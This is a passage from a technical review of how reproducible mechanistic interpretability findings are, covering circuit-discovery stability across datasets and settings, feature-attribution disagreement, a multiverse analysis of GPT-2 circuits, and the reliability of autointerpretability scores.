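| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
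| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The last mean covers only five combinations. For those five, the mean is 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets, so including the verb task makes the bootstrap's effect look smaller than it was on the other two tasks.

GPT-2 small's perfect score on verb agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it would otherwise be, because the circuit had only one edge in most of the configurations tested. This also weakens the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that circuits become less stable in larger models. Without the verb agreement result, the comparison between GPT-2 small and the Llama models relies on a single task, IOI, and the models differ in more than size.

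In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Méloux and colleagues write that circuits changed dramatically in almost every case. That description fits the bootstrap results for Greater-Than and for IOI in the Llama models. But an overlap of 0.88 between circuits from new datasets is not a dramatic change, and small circuits with that overlap may differ by only one edge.

### Why did the bootstrap disturb circuits most?

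The order of the three means is odd, because the bootstrap imitates drawing new samples and so should change a circuit about as much as new datasets of the same size do. For an average over n prompts, the variance is about σ²/n in both cases, where σ is the standard deviation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts. But a new dataset is also a finite sample, so its scores contain sampling noise too.

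Duplicated examples could contribute to the variation between circuits found on bootstrap datasets. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average and includes others two or more times. Bootstrap datasets usually vary about as much as new datasets would, but they can vary too much if the original data happen to contain a rare, extreme prompt. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.1 on 99 prompts and 4.0 on the hundredth, for an average of 0.139. The average is 0.100 in a resample without the extreme prompt and 0.217 in one with three copies. About 8% of resamples contain three or more copies. If only one prompt in a thousand is that extreme, nine in ten new datasets of 100 prompts would contain none, and their averages would be close to one another. Méloux and colleagues do not report how duplicates affected their results, so this explanation is a conjecture.

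A difference in dataset size would be a simpler explanation. The paper does not report the sizes either, but its other results allow a rough check. If a fixed circuit has error rate p, the error measured on n independent prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the variance corresponds to about 90 prompts under the bootstrap and about 760 with new datasets. The calculation ignores changes in the circuit itself, which also affect the error, but it gives a larger n for the new datasets in all eight combinations. Either the new datasets were larger, or they were more alike than independent samples would be, perhaps because the generator drew on a short list of words. Both would raise the overlap between circuits.

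On IOI, the bootstrap resamples and the new datasets may have contained different kinds of data. The average circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% on new datasets. Resampling cannot explain this gap, since the error on the original data was about 65%. Méloux and colleagues took an existing IOI dataset from one earlier paper and a prompt generator from another. If they resampled the existing dataset and used the generator to make the new ones, the comparison changes both the sampling method and the data source.

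The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore poor evidence that the bootstrap exaggerates instability or that circuits are robust to new data. A cleaner experiment would draw new datasets the same size as the original from one generator, then compare the circuits found on them with those found on bootstrap resamples of the original.

### Other settings on the same data

Running EAP again on the same prompts should return the same circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* points out that the method has no explicit source of randomness, so only tiny rounding differences could alter the scores. This expectation is based on how the algorithm works, and Méloux and colleagues report no exact reruns. An older method, automated circuit discovery (ACDC), removes connections one at a time and checks whether the output changes. Researchers usually treat ACDC as deterministic too, but *All Circuits Lead to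 Rome* reports substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which the search visited attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

Even if rerunning an analysis gives the same circuit, other settings might give a different one. Méloux and colleagues varied three settings while keeping the data fixed: the scoring method, the *aggregation* (whether an edge's scores are combined by sum or median), and the *intervention* (the kind of activity that replaces the original). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it unclear whether average activity or activity from another input is the better replacement in a given experiment, so a competent analyst might use either.

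For each task, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the *median circuit*, the most central of the set. The table shows some results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the published overlaps and circuit sizes.

| Task | What differs from the median circuit's configuration | Edges (compared, median) | Shared edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
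| Greater-Than | Aggregation and intervention | 10, 28 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Greater-Than | Intervention only | 33, 28 | 14 | 0.298 |
| Greater-Than | Intervention only | 16, 28 | 16 | 0.571 |
| IOI | Scoring method, plus aggregation or intervention | 9, 6 | 1 | 0.071 |
| IOI | Aggregation only, or intervention only | 7, 6 | 2 | 0.182 |

In both of the lowest results, two settings differ from those that produced the median circuit. For Greater-Than, the median circuit came from EAP-IG on inputs, with summed scores and average activity as the replacement. The circuit with an overlap of 0.086 came from the same scoring method, but with median aggregation and replacement activity from the corrupted prompt. For IOI, two configurations of EAP-IG on inputs produced the same median circuit. Clean-corrupted, whose circuit had an overlap of 0.071, differs from both in scoring method. It also differs from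 one in aggregation and from the other in replacement activity. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low IOI overlap to the scoring method, but their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the second change.

Changing a single setting could still alter the circuit substantially. On IOI, changing only the aggregation reduced the overlap to 0.182. Verb agreement was more robust. Changing the aggregation or the intervention left overlaps of 0.81 to 0.96, and changing the scoring method left overlaps of 0.53 to 0.58.

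Some low overlaps come from differences in size. In Llama-3.2-1B without instruction tuning, the lowest overlap on IOI was 0.016, between a circuit of 448 edges and a median circuit of seven edges. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one. The Greater-Than result of 0.086 reflects a real conflict, because seven of the ten edges in the smaller circuit are missing from the larger one.

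A change of settings can also alter a circuit just by breaking a near tie differently, so resampling noise is a useful comparison. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, the overlap between bootstrap circuits had a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so an overlap of 0.086 is about two standard deviations below the mean. On IOI, the mean was 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.26, so an overlap of 0.071 is only one standard deviation below the mean and would not be unusual between two resamples analysed with the same settings. The comparison is rough because overlap with a central circuit tends to be higher than overlap between an arbitrary pair. Running every configuration on the same resamples, which is the crossed design from generalizability theory, would show how much the settings themselves contribute.

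On IOI, the five configurations that replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from the corrupted prompt found circuits of three to twelve edges. Each circuit disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 69% of prompts. This error rate changed only when the intervention changed, rising to 72% and 82%. Perhaps circuits this small barely affect the output, which then depends mostly on what replaces the rest of the model. If so, the experiment shows that the search is unstable when it returns poor circuits, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the behaviour well.

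On Greater-Than, the circuits of 10 and 28 edges had almost the same error, 20% and 19%, so it is unclear whether several different circuits can be equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tried nine noise strengths on GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. They acknowledge that changing the strength also changes the question, from which edges matter for small deviations to which matter for large ones.

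### A more stable way of scoring edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation under resampling to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. The method moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps and gives every gradient the same weight:

EAP-IG score = (total change in activity / K) × (sum of the K gradients)

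The steps are equal at the input, but the activity on an edge deep inside the model may hardly move during one step and jump during the next. The gradient matters only as far as the activity moves while that gradient applies. The alternative, *conductance-based EAP* (CEAP), therefore weights each gradient by the actual movement:

CEAP score = sum over the K steps of (gradient at that step × change in activity during that step)

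Suppose two edges each have a gradient of 2.0 in the first step and 0.2 in the second, and the activity of each rises from 0 to 1 over the two steps. EAP-IG gives both edges a score of (1/2) × 2.2 = 1.1, regardless of how the rise is divided between the steps. If the first edge's activity rises by 0.9 and then 0.1, CEAP gives it 1.8 + 0.02 = 1.82. If the second edge's activity rises by 0.1 and then 0.9, CEAP gives it 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38. EAP-IG would rank the two edges equally, although the first contributes almost five times as much to the change in output.

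Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call *additive order preservation*. If a model's output is a sum of separate branches, the branch that would change the output most if frozen gets the largest score in absolute value. EAP-IG's scores lack this property. The proof covers only sums, whereas real models combine their parts in more complicated ways. Wu and colleagues answer that transformers, the architecture behind these language models, repeatedly add the outputs of their components, and that any smooth function looks like a sum when the changes are small. The theorem concerns ranking edges correctly for one pair of prompts, so it does not by itself imply that circuits will agree across datasets.

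The evidence that CEAP is more stable comes from experiments with four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, on the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used. For each task, the researchers took about 10,000 prompts and drew four datasets of 1,000 without replacement, so that no dataset contained added duplicates. They searched for circuits of many sizes, one template at a time. Overall, the mean overlap between CEAP circuits was higher than between EAP-IG circuits, or about the same. Faithfulness was comparable, so CEAP did not gain its stability by selecting edges that are irrelevant to the task. The abstract's claim of "substantially" lower variance seems a little strong, because the results include ties. Four datasets also give only six pairwise overlaps, which are not independent because each circuit appears in three of them.

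CEAP reduces variation due to resampling. Wu and colleagues did not test whether it also makes circuits less sensitive to the choice of aggregation or intervention, and there is no obvious reason why it should. CEAP also gives analysts another defensible scoring method to choose from.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a circuit discovery competition, instead makes three changes to how the search picks edges. One is to use the bootstrap to identify edges whose scores are consistent across resamples. The resulting circuits were more faithful than those from earlier methods. Greater faithfulness is not evidence that the circuits also agree better between datasets, although avoiding edges with erratic scores should help.

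### Different wordings, different circuits

According to Wu and colleagues, better scoring does little to reduce the variation caused by changes in wording, because the model itself may process different templates differently. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

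Wu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the mean overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, the highest of their three means. Wu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, but its averages do not support that claim well. However, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. If half of a dataset uses one template and half another, the averaged scores will favour the strongest edges of both. A second dataset with the same mixture will then give nearly the same circuit, even if no single prompt uses all of it. The paraphrasing experiment also left out the verb task, where the split in GPT-2 small was clear.

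Training a model to use fewer connections does not necessarily make it reuse one circuit for all wordings. Wu and colleagues examined such sparse models on two programming tasks and found different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been using the same parts for more purposes.

How far this generalizes is unsettled. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible, while the abstract of the full paper says only that it may be challenging. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments cover small models and a limited set of templates. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* also reports some common mechanisms behind two very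 different prompt styles, one that describes a task and one that gives examples of it. Templates could share some parts of a circuit and differ in others. If so, a circuit found from a dataset with nine prompts from one template for every one from another will mostly describe the first template, however large the dataset is.

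## Can a finding repeat and still depend on the analyst's choices?

The simplest examples come from *feature attribution*, which scores each part of an input, such as a word in a sentence, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Several popular attribution methods are deterministic, so rerunning one on the same input gives the same scores. Two of these methods can still disagree about which word mattered most.

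### Two exact answers about one prediction

Suppose a model computes a score from two input features, a and b:

score = 3 × min(a, 1) + b

An input with a = 2 and b = 1 has a score of 4. The *vanilla gradient* method measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. Since a is above 1, a slight change in it doesn't affect the score. The method therefore assigns an attribution of 0 to a and 1 to b.

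*Integrated gradients*, the idea behind EAP-IG, moves in a straight line from a baseline input, here a = 0 and b = 0, to the real one. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline. The gradient for a is 3 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so a's attribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3, while b's is 1 × 1 = 1. Now a is the more important feature. If the analyst moves the baseline to a = 1 and b = 0, a's attribution drops back to 0.

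All these numbers are correct, and a rerun would reproduce them exactly. The vanilla gradient measures the effect of small changes around the actual input, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference in score between the baseline and the input. An analyst who only wants to know which feature mattered more could defend either method.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes each of these methods as a set of such mathematical choices. Besides the baseline and the path, the choices include how to define a feature's absence and how to generate altered inputs.

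In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the explanations often conflicted, which they called the *disagreement problem*. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had run into such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some attribution methods, such as LIME, sample altered inputs at random, so part of their disagreement with other methods may be random variation between runs.

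The survey also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, and concludes that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. That doesn't quite follow from the theorem as stated, because methods that all fail the same requirement could still agree.

Some disagreements may come from flaws in a particular method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two classifiers based on the language model BERT, using both natural text and artificial sequences of periods and commas. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular words or positions. Other disagreements arise because the question has changed, and these are not evidence of poor analytic stability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points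 out that when a model writes text, the same method gives different results depending on what the analyst wants to explain. The words already written may be a proper part of the explanation for the next word, but a distraction when the question is how the prompt influenced the answer.

Circuit searches based on attribution scores have the same weakness, because the analyst must choose a cutoff for the scores. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes a single set of scores under many configurations and records how often each edge survives. If an edge survives under only a few configurations, its inclusion in the circuit depends partly on the analyst's choices.

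### A grid of 15,840 analyses

In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems must file documents that include a description of the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) investigates whether circuits could support such descriptions. If they could, two competent analysts who studied the same system with the same software but different defensible settings should file compatible descriptions.

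This single-author preprint covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, the naming task (IOI). Mahale varied seven choices, or *axes*, and took every option from a published implementation. The axes were the objective used to score edges (seven options), the ablation method (seven), the method of corrupting prompts (four), the metric for judging a circuit (four), the threshold the circuit must meet (three), the prompt variant (two) and the random seed (five).

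Two of the ablation methods never use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Combining these with the objectives, prompt variants and seeds gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 circuit searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each search gives 18,480 *specifications*, each of which is one combination of choices. Every search with one of the objectives crashed because of a software bug, which Mahale did not fix because the software was part of what the study tested. That left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 gave usable results.

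A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement. In the main version, the statement gave the layers where the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used ordinary code for this step because a language model would have added variation. The plan was public before the main run, and Mahale had drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, which left less room to tailor the analysis to the results.

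### Flip rate and modal share

The *flip rate*, F, is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that give a particular statement, the sum runs over all statements, and N is the total number of specifications. The *modal share* is the fraction of specifications that give the most common statement.

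Suppose ten specifications lead to five "early" statements, three "late" and two "middle". The flip rate is 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1)/(10×9) = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69, and the modal share is 0.5. If the other five statements were all "late", the flip rate would be 1 − 40/90 = 0.56, with the same modal share. The flip rate therefore also depends on how the other five statements are divided.

With many specifications, the flip rate cannot exceed about 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of possible statements. This limit is 0.5 for two statements and 0.89 for nine.

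### Early layers or late layers?

Mahale found nine different statements, with a flip rate of 0.732 and a modal share of 0.411. The 95% interval for the flip rate, 0.725 to 0.738, comes from resampling the specifications and applies only to this grid. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if enough specifications agree on it. The most lenient standard in the plan required a modal share of 0.80, which this result did not meet.

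The most common statement was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale says that the two contradict each other, but part of the conflict may be due to circuit size. All 2,067 usable circuits with 10,000 edges received the same statement, which, given the published counts, must have been "early layers, distributed". Such a circuit contains almost a third of the model's 32,491 edges and probably touches nearly every component, so calling it "early" does little to locate the behaviour. An analyst who kept only the ten strongest edges might find them in late layers without contradicting the statement about the larger circuit.

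Size does not explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27% of pairs still differed in the layers named. The result also depends little on where the size classes begin and end. Under ten alternatives, which either redrew the boundaries or dropped size from the statement, flip rates were between 0.57 and 0.77. The simplest statement, a two-way description meant for a person affected by the system's decision, had a flip rate of 0.395, not far below its maximum of 0.5.

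To find out which choices mattered, Mahale *standardised* one axis at a time, which means comparing only specifications that share the same option on that axis:

| Axis standardised | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7316 | – |
| Metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Ablation method | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Discovery objective | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Corruption | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
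| Prompt variant | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Agreeing on a metric would help more than agreeing on anything else in the list, but analysts who used the same metric would still make different statements roughly 59% of the time.

### What the seed result leaves open

The last row of the table seems to show a finding that repeats well but depends heavily on the analyst's choices. In this study, the seed determines which prompts are analysed, so changing it tests reliability on a new sample of prompts. If standardising the seed barely lowers the flip rate, it may seem that new prompts rarely change the statement.

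An invented example shows why this conclusion does not follow. Suppose there are two seeds and two metrics, and the statement depends on how they are paired:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | early | late |
| Seed 2 | late | early |

Suppose each cell contains 100 specifications that differ only in ways that do not affect the statement. Then 200 specifications give "early" and 200 give "late", so the flip rate is 0.501. Within each seed, 100 specifications give "early" and 100 give "late", so the flip rate is 0.503. Standardising the seed therefore does not reduce the flip rate, even though changing only the seed flips the statement every time.

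In the terms of generalizability theory, the seed in this example has no effect on average, only an interaction with the metric. Standardising the seed compares pairs that share a seed with pairs in general, but the pairs that share a seed still differ in their metrics. Reliability concerns pairs that share everything except the seed. A large reduction from standardising, like the one for the metric, shows that an axis matters, but a reduction near zero doesn't show that the axis is unimportant.

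Mahale does not report the flip rate when only the seed varies. The rate should be calculable from the existing results by applying the same formula within groups of up to five specifications that differ only in their seed. Mahale does note that the seeds form no visible pattern in a chart that orders all the specifications by their statements. The seeds in the invented example would form no pattern either, because each seed accounts for half of the "early" statements and half of the "late" ones.

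Indirect evidence suggests that new prompts matter little here. Mahale attributed 88% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) to ablation, corruption, the threshold and the metric, which leaves at most about 12% for seeds and their interactions. But circuits of equal size can lie in different layers, so this does not settle how often the statement changes. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.88 for this model and task with new datasets, which also suggests that new prompts have little effect, though they used a different search procedure. It is plausible that the statements in Mahale's study would usually repeat with new prompts, but nobody has shown it. The study does establish that they depend on analysis choices.

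### Circuit size and discarded analyses

No circuit met the threshold in 52.3% of the specifications, and the failure rate varied widely by metric. Only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed with comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit impairs the behaviour. With sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs on its own, 3,083 of 3,960 failed. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable results instead of the planned 25%. The flip rate of 0.732 comes from this unbalanced set and could have been different with equal numbers of results for each metric.

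An analyst who used one of the discarded specifications would have had nothing to report, while a colleague using another metric would have reported a finding. If "no circuit" counts as a tenth possible result, it is the most common one, with a share of 0.52, and the flip rate is 0.67.

Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale created random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones and passed them through the same program. Over all sizes together, the random circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.677. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 0.275 for the discovered circuits and 0.423 for the random ones. A selection of sizes shows why:

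| Edges in the circuit | Usable specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component of the model, so they all get the same statement. This result is perfectly stable only because the statement is too coarse to reflect differences between the circuits.

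The 0.275 flip rate for discovered circuits needs the same caution. Pairs of 10-edge circuits and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits make up 89% of the equal-sized pairs, so the figure is roughly a weighted average of their flip rates, 0.454 and zero. Without the two largest sizes, where no statement flips, the published table implies a flip rate of about 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The searches find something that random selection misses, but analysts who chose circuits of the same moderate size would still disagree almost half the time.

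Differences in size also lower the overlap between circuits. The median pair shared only 4% of its edges, but 18% of all pairs consist of a circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000, whose overlap cannot exceed 0.1%.

The size analysis also suggests that standardising two axes together might help much more than the earlier table implies. The interaction between ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and fixing the size reduced the flip rate more than standardising any single axis. Standardising only one of the two leaves the effect of the other in place, just as standardising only the seed did nothing in the invented example. Mahale is right that no single axis solves the problem, but the published figures for single axes don't show how much standardising both ablation and corruption would help.

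### Different circuits, one mechanism?

The differences between circuits may be harmless. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a search may pick one of many circuits that do the same job. A model often has several routes to the same answer, so removing one has little effect while the others remain. A search that deletes edges one by one must keep some route, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

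The experiment used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some other words, then the start of the first sequence again, and must produce the next word of that sequence. The prompts used words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. Running ACDC on five Pythia models, with three independent sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, produced 75 circuits.

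The edges were not very reliable. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges from one condition appeared in all three circuits. Some of this variation may not be due to the prompts, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that rerunning the search with identical seeds could return slightly different circuits. The circuits' accuracy was much more reliable. On average, a circuit did about as well on test prompts from another set as on its own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 for the five models.

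Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band (0.366 against 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B). Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found in only one band helped that band in particular by adding them to the core of edges found in all five conditions. The accuracy gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. These edges therefore seem to be general-purpose, even though the search found them with only one kind of word.

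A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, using a cue to indicate which one applied. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required answering from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under one rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can thus detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. Pretrained models may contain less distinct mechanisms, and the transfer test on the copying task could easily have missed advantages smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy.

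The evidence for interchangeable circuits also depends on analysis choices. In Pythia-1.4B, the extra edges helped other bands 97% as much as their own when the replacement activity came from corrupted prompts, but 66% as much when it was an average. With average ablation, the advantage on their own band was not statistically significant and the core circuit barely worked, so the 66% figure is weak evidence of specialisation, though it makes the 97% figure seem less reliable. Accuracy also depended on which edges were kept during evaluation. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in a circuit, including edges the search rejected. For the core circuit in Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

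Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance given their accuracy. Mahale argues that if all the circuits carried the same mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits also have low kappa, which weakens this reply. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Circuits that transfer almost perfectly can therefore have a low kappa if their rare errors are independent. These errors may come from the replaced activity, which can disturb two versions of the same mechanism on different prompts.

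Kappa also depends on whether the circuits were scored on the same prompts. It will be near zero if one circuit's verdict on a prompt is paired with another circuit's verdict on an unrelated prompt. Mahale's seeds select different prompts, and the paper does not say whether all circuits were scored on a common set. A similar mismatch could explain the odd result that same-band circuits, which come from different sets of prompts, had a lower kappa than circuits from different bands. Rerunning the comparison on one shared test set would settle this conjecture.

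Many of the circuits in Mahale's grid may not work. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. If a circuit counts as correct when it scores the right name above the wrong one, 0.51 is about chance, and two circuits performing at chance will make unrelated errors. This undermines the claim that the circuits are equivalent versions of a mechanism, but it does not show that the model has several mechanisms.

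However, the findings of Bayat Makou and colleagues do not carry over easily to Mahale's grid, because they mostly changed the prompts and kept the search settings fixed, whereas Mahale changed the settings. When they did replace ACDC with EAP-IG and kept the circuits the same size, the new circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC, so the two methods' circuits are clearly not interchangeable. Mahale's searches used methods from the same family as EAP-IG, so it would be wrong to dismiss the different circuits they found as equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

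If one analyst reports "early layers" and another "late layers", their statements conflict even if the circuits are completely interchangeable. With interchangeable circuits, however, the analysts could instead describe the shared computation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what followed, and avoid claims about location that depend on which route the search happened to keep. Mahale also tested whether the statements varied more than the circuits' behaviour did. Overall they did, by 0.334, but the difference fell short of the planned minimum of 0.10 at six of the ten circuit sizes, and at five of those six it was negative. The data therefore don't show whether the statements exaggerate differences between mechanisms in general.

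Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m with 924 searches and three seeds instead of five, but had not done so when the paper appeared. On the copying task in that model, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's gave the right answer on only 15% of prompts. If the circuits for the naming task perform as poorly, the share of specifications that produce no usable circuit will be as important a result as the flip rate.

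## Can a finding survive changes of analysis and still fail to repeat?

Mahale's statements about circuits depended on the analyst's choices, although new prompts probably mattered little. A finding can also hold across analyses but change with new prompts. Suppose the researcher scores her circuit on only ten prompts and computes the score in three defensible ways. On one batch of prompts she gets 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96. On the next batch she gets 0.56, 0.55 and 0.57. Within each batch, all three analyses use the same ten prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts affects all three scores. Someone who saw only one batch would call the finding robust because the analyses agree, but that agreement doesn't show how much the result would change with new data.

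### Scores for descriptions of features

Autointerpretability scores come close to this pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues tested four of them:

- *Simulation*: a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *Detection*: the model judges which passages activate the feature. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.
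- *Fuzzing*: the model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the feature responds to those words. The scale is the same as for detection.
- *Purity*: the model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. The score is high if the feature is most active on the passages that express it.

The features came from sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, did all the scoring. The experiments compared four text collections, two models for writing the descriptions, four wordings of each description (the original and three paraphrases), and five draws of example passages. Each draw contained ten passages chosen at random from the 100 on which the feature was most active.

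The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, which is high if features keep their scores when the item on the left changes.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Explaining model | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Draw of passages | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Text collection | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |

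Simulation scores were stable when the explanations were reworded, partly stable when a different model wrote the explanations, and not stable on a new draw. Results for Apertus-8B were similar, at 0.930 across wordings and −0.049 across draws. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look more stable than they were. But when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases for Pythia-160M, the ICC was still 0.797.

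Fuzzing does not fit the pattern, since its ICC was lower across wordings than across draws. Its average scores were barely above chance, between 0.51 and 0.57 in nearly every condition, so there was little for any analysis to reproduce.

### Steady averages, changing top tens

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that an average over many features can look steady while the individual scores change. For detection on Apertus-8B, for example, the average score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, but the ICC was only 0.071.

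Averaging over many features explains this. Within one draw, the standard deviation of the scores across features was about 0.05. With 159 features, the average has a standard error of about 0.05/√159 = 0.004, even if every difference between features is noise. The average can therefore be steady because there are many features, even if no single feature has a dependable score.

A ranking is not protected in this way, because it depends on the individual scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the published overlaps imply that two wordings typically shared seven of their ten highest-scoring features, and the two explaining models shared four. Two draws shared about 0.3 features on average, slightly fewer than the 0.4 expected by chance.

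Detection scores are also coarse. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict on ten passages that activate the feature and ten that do not, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05, which is as large as the standard deviation across features in the draw experiment. Many features must have tied, and the tie-breaking rule may have determined which features made the top ten.

This matters to anyone who selects features by score, for example to study them closely or to steer the model with them. If the ranking is mostly noise, the selected features are mainly the ones whose passages happened to give them high scores. Their scores will tend to fall back towards the average on a new draw of passages.

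### A shift that all features shared

The averages were not steady for every metric. These are the means in each draw:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
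| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

If every feature had received its own random passages, chance differences would have mostly averaged out. For simulation on Apertus-8B, two averages should rarely have differed by more than about 0.06, but the largest difference was 0.587. The draws also rank in the same order for both models, although the models have different features. In draw 4, the average description predicted activity worse than chance.

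Something must therefore have affected nearly all features at once. Van der Ben and colleagues do not explain the shift, but their table shows that the detection averages hardly moved. Detection only distinguishes active from inactive passages, whereas simulation and purity depend on how strongly the feature was active on each passage. One possibility is that each draw took the same positions from the ranked list of 100 passages for every feature, as happens when a program resets its random seed before each selection. If the scoring model also tends to give higher or lower ratings as it works through a list, the order of the passages would shift all the correlations in the same direction. The researchers could check this conjecture by shuffling the passages before scoring them.

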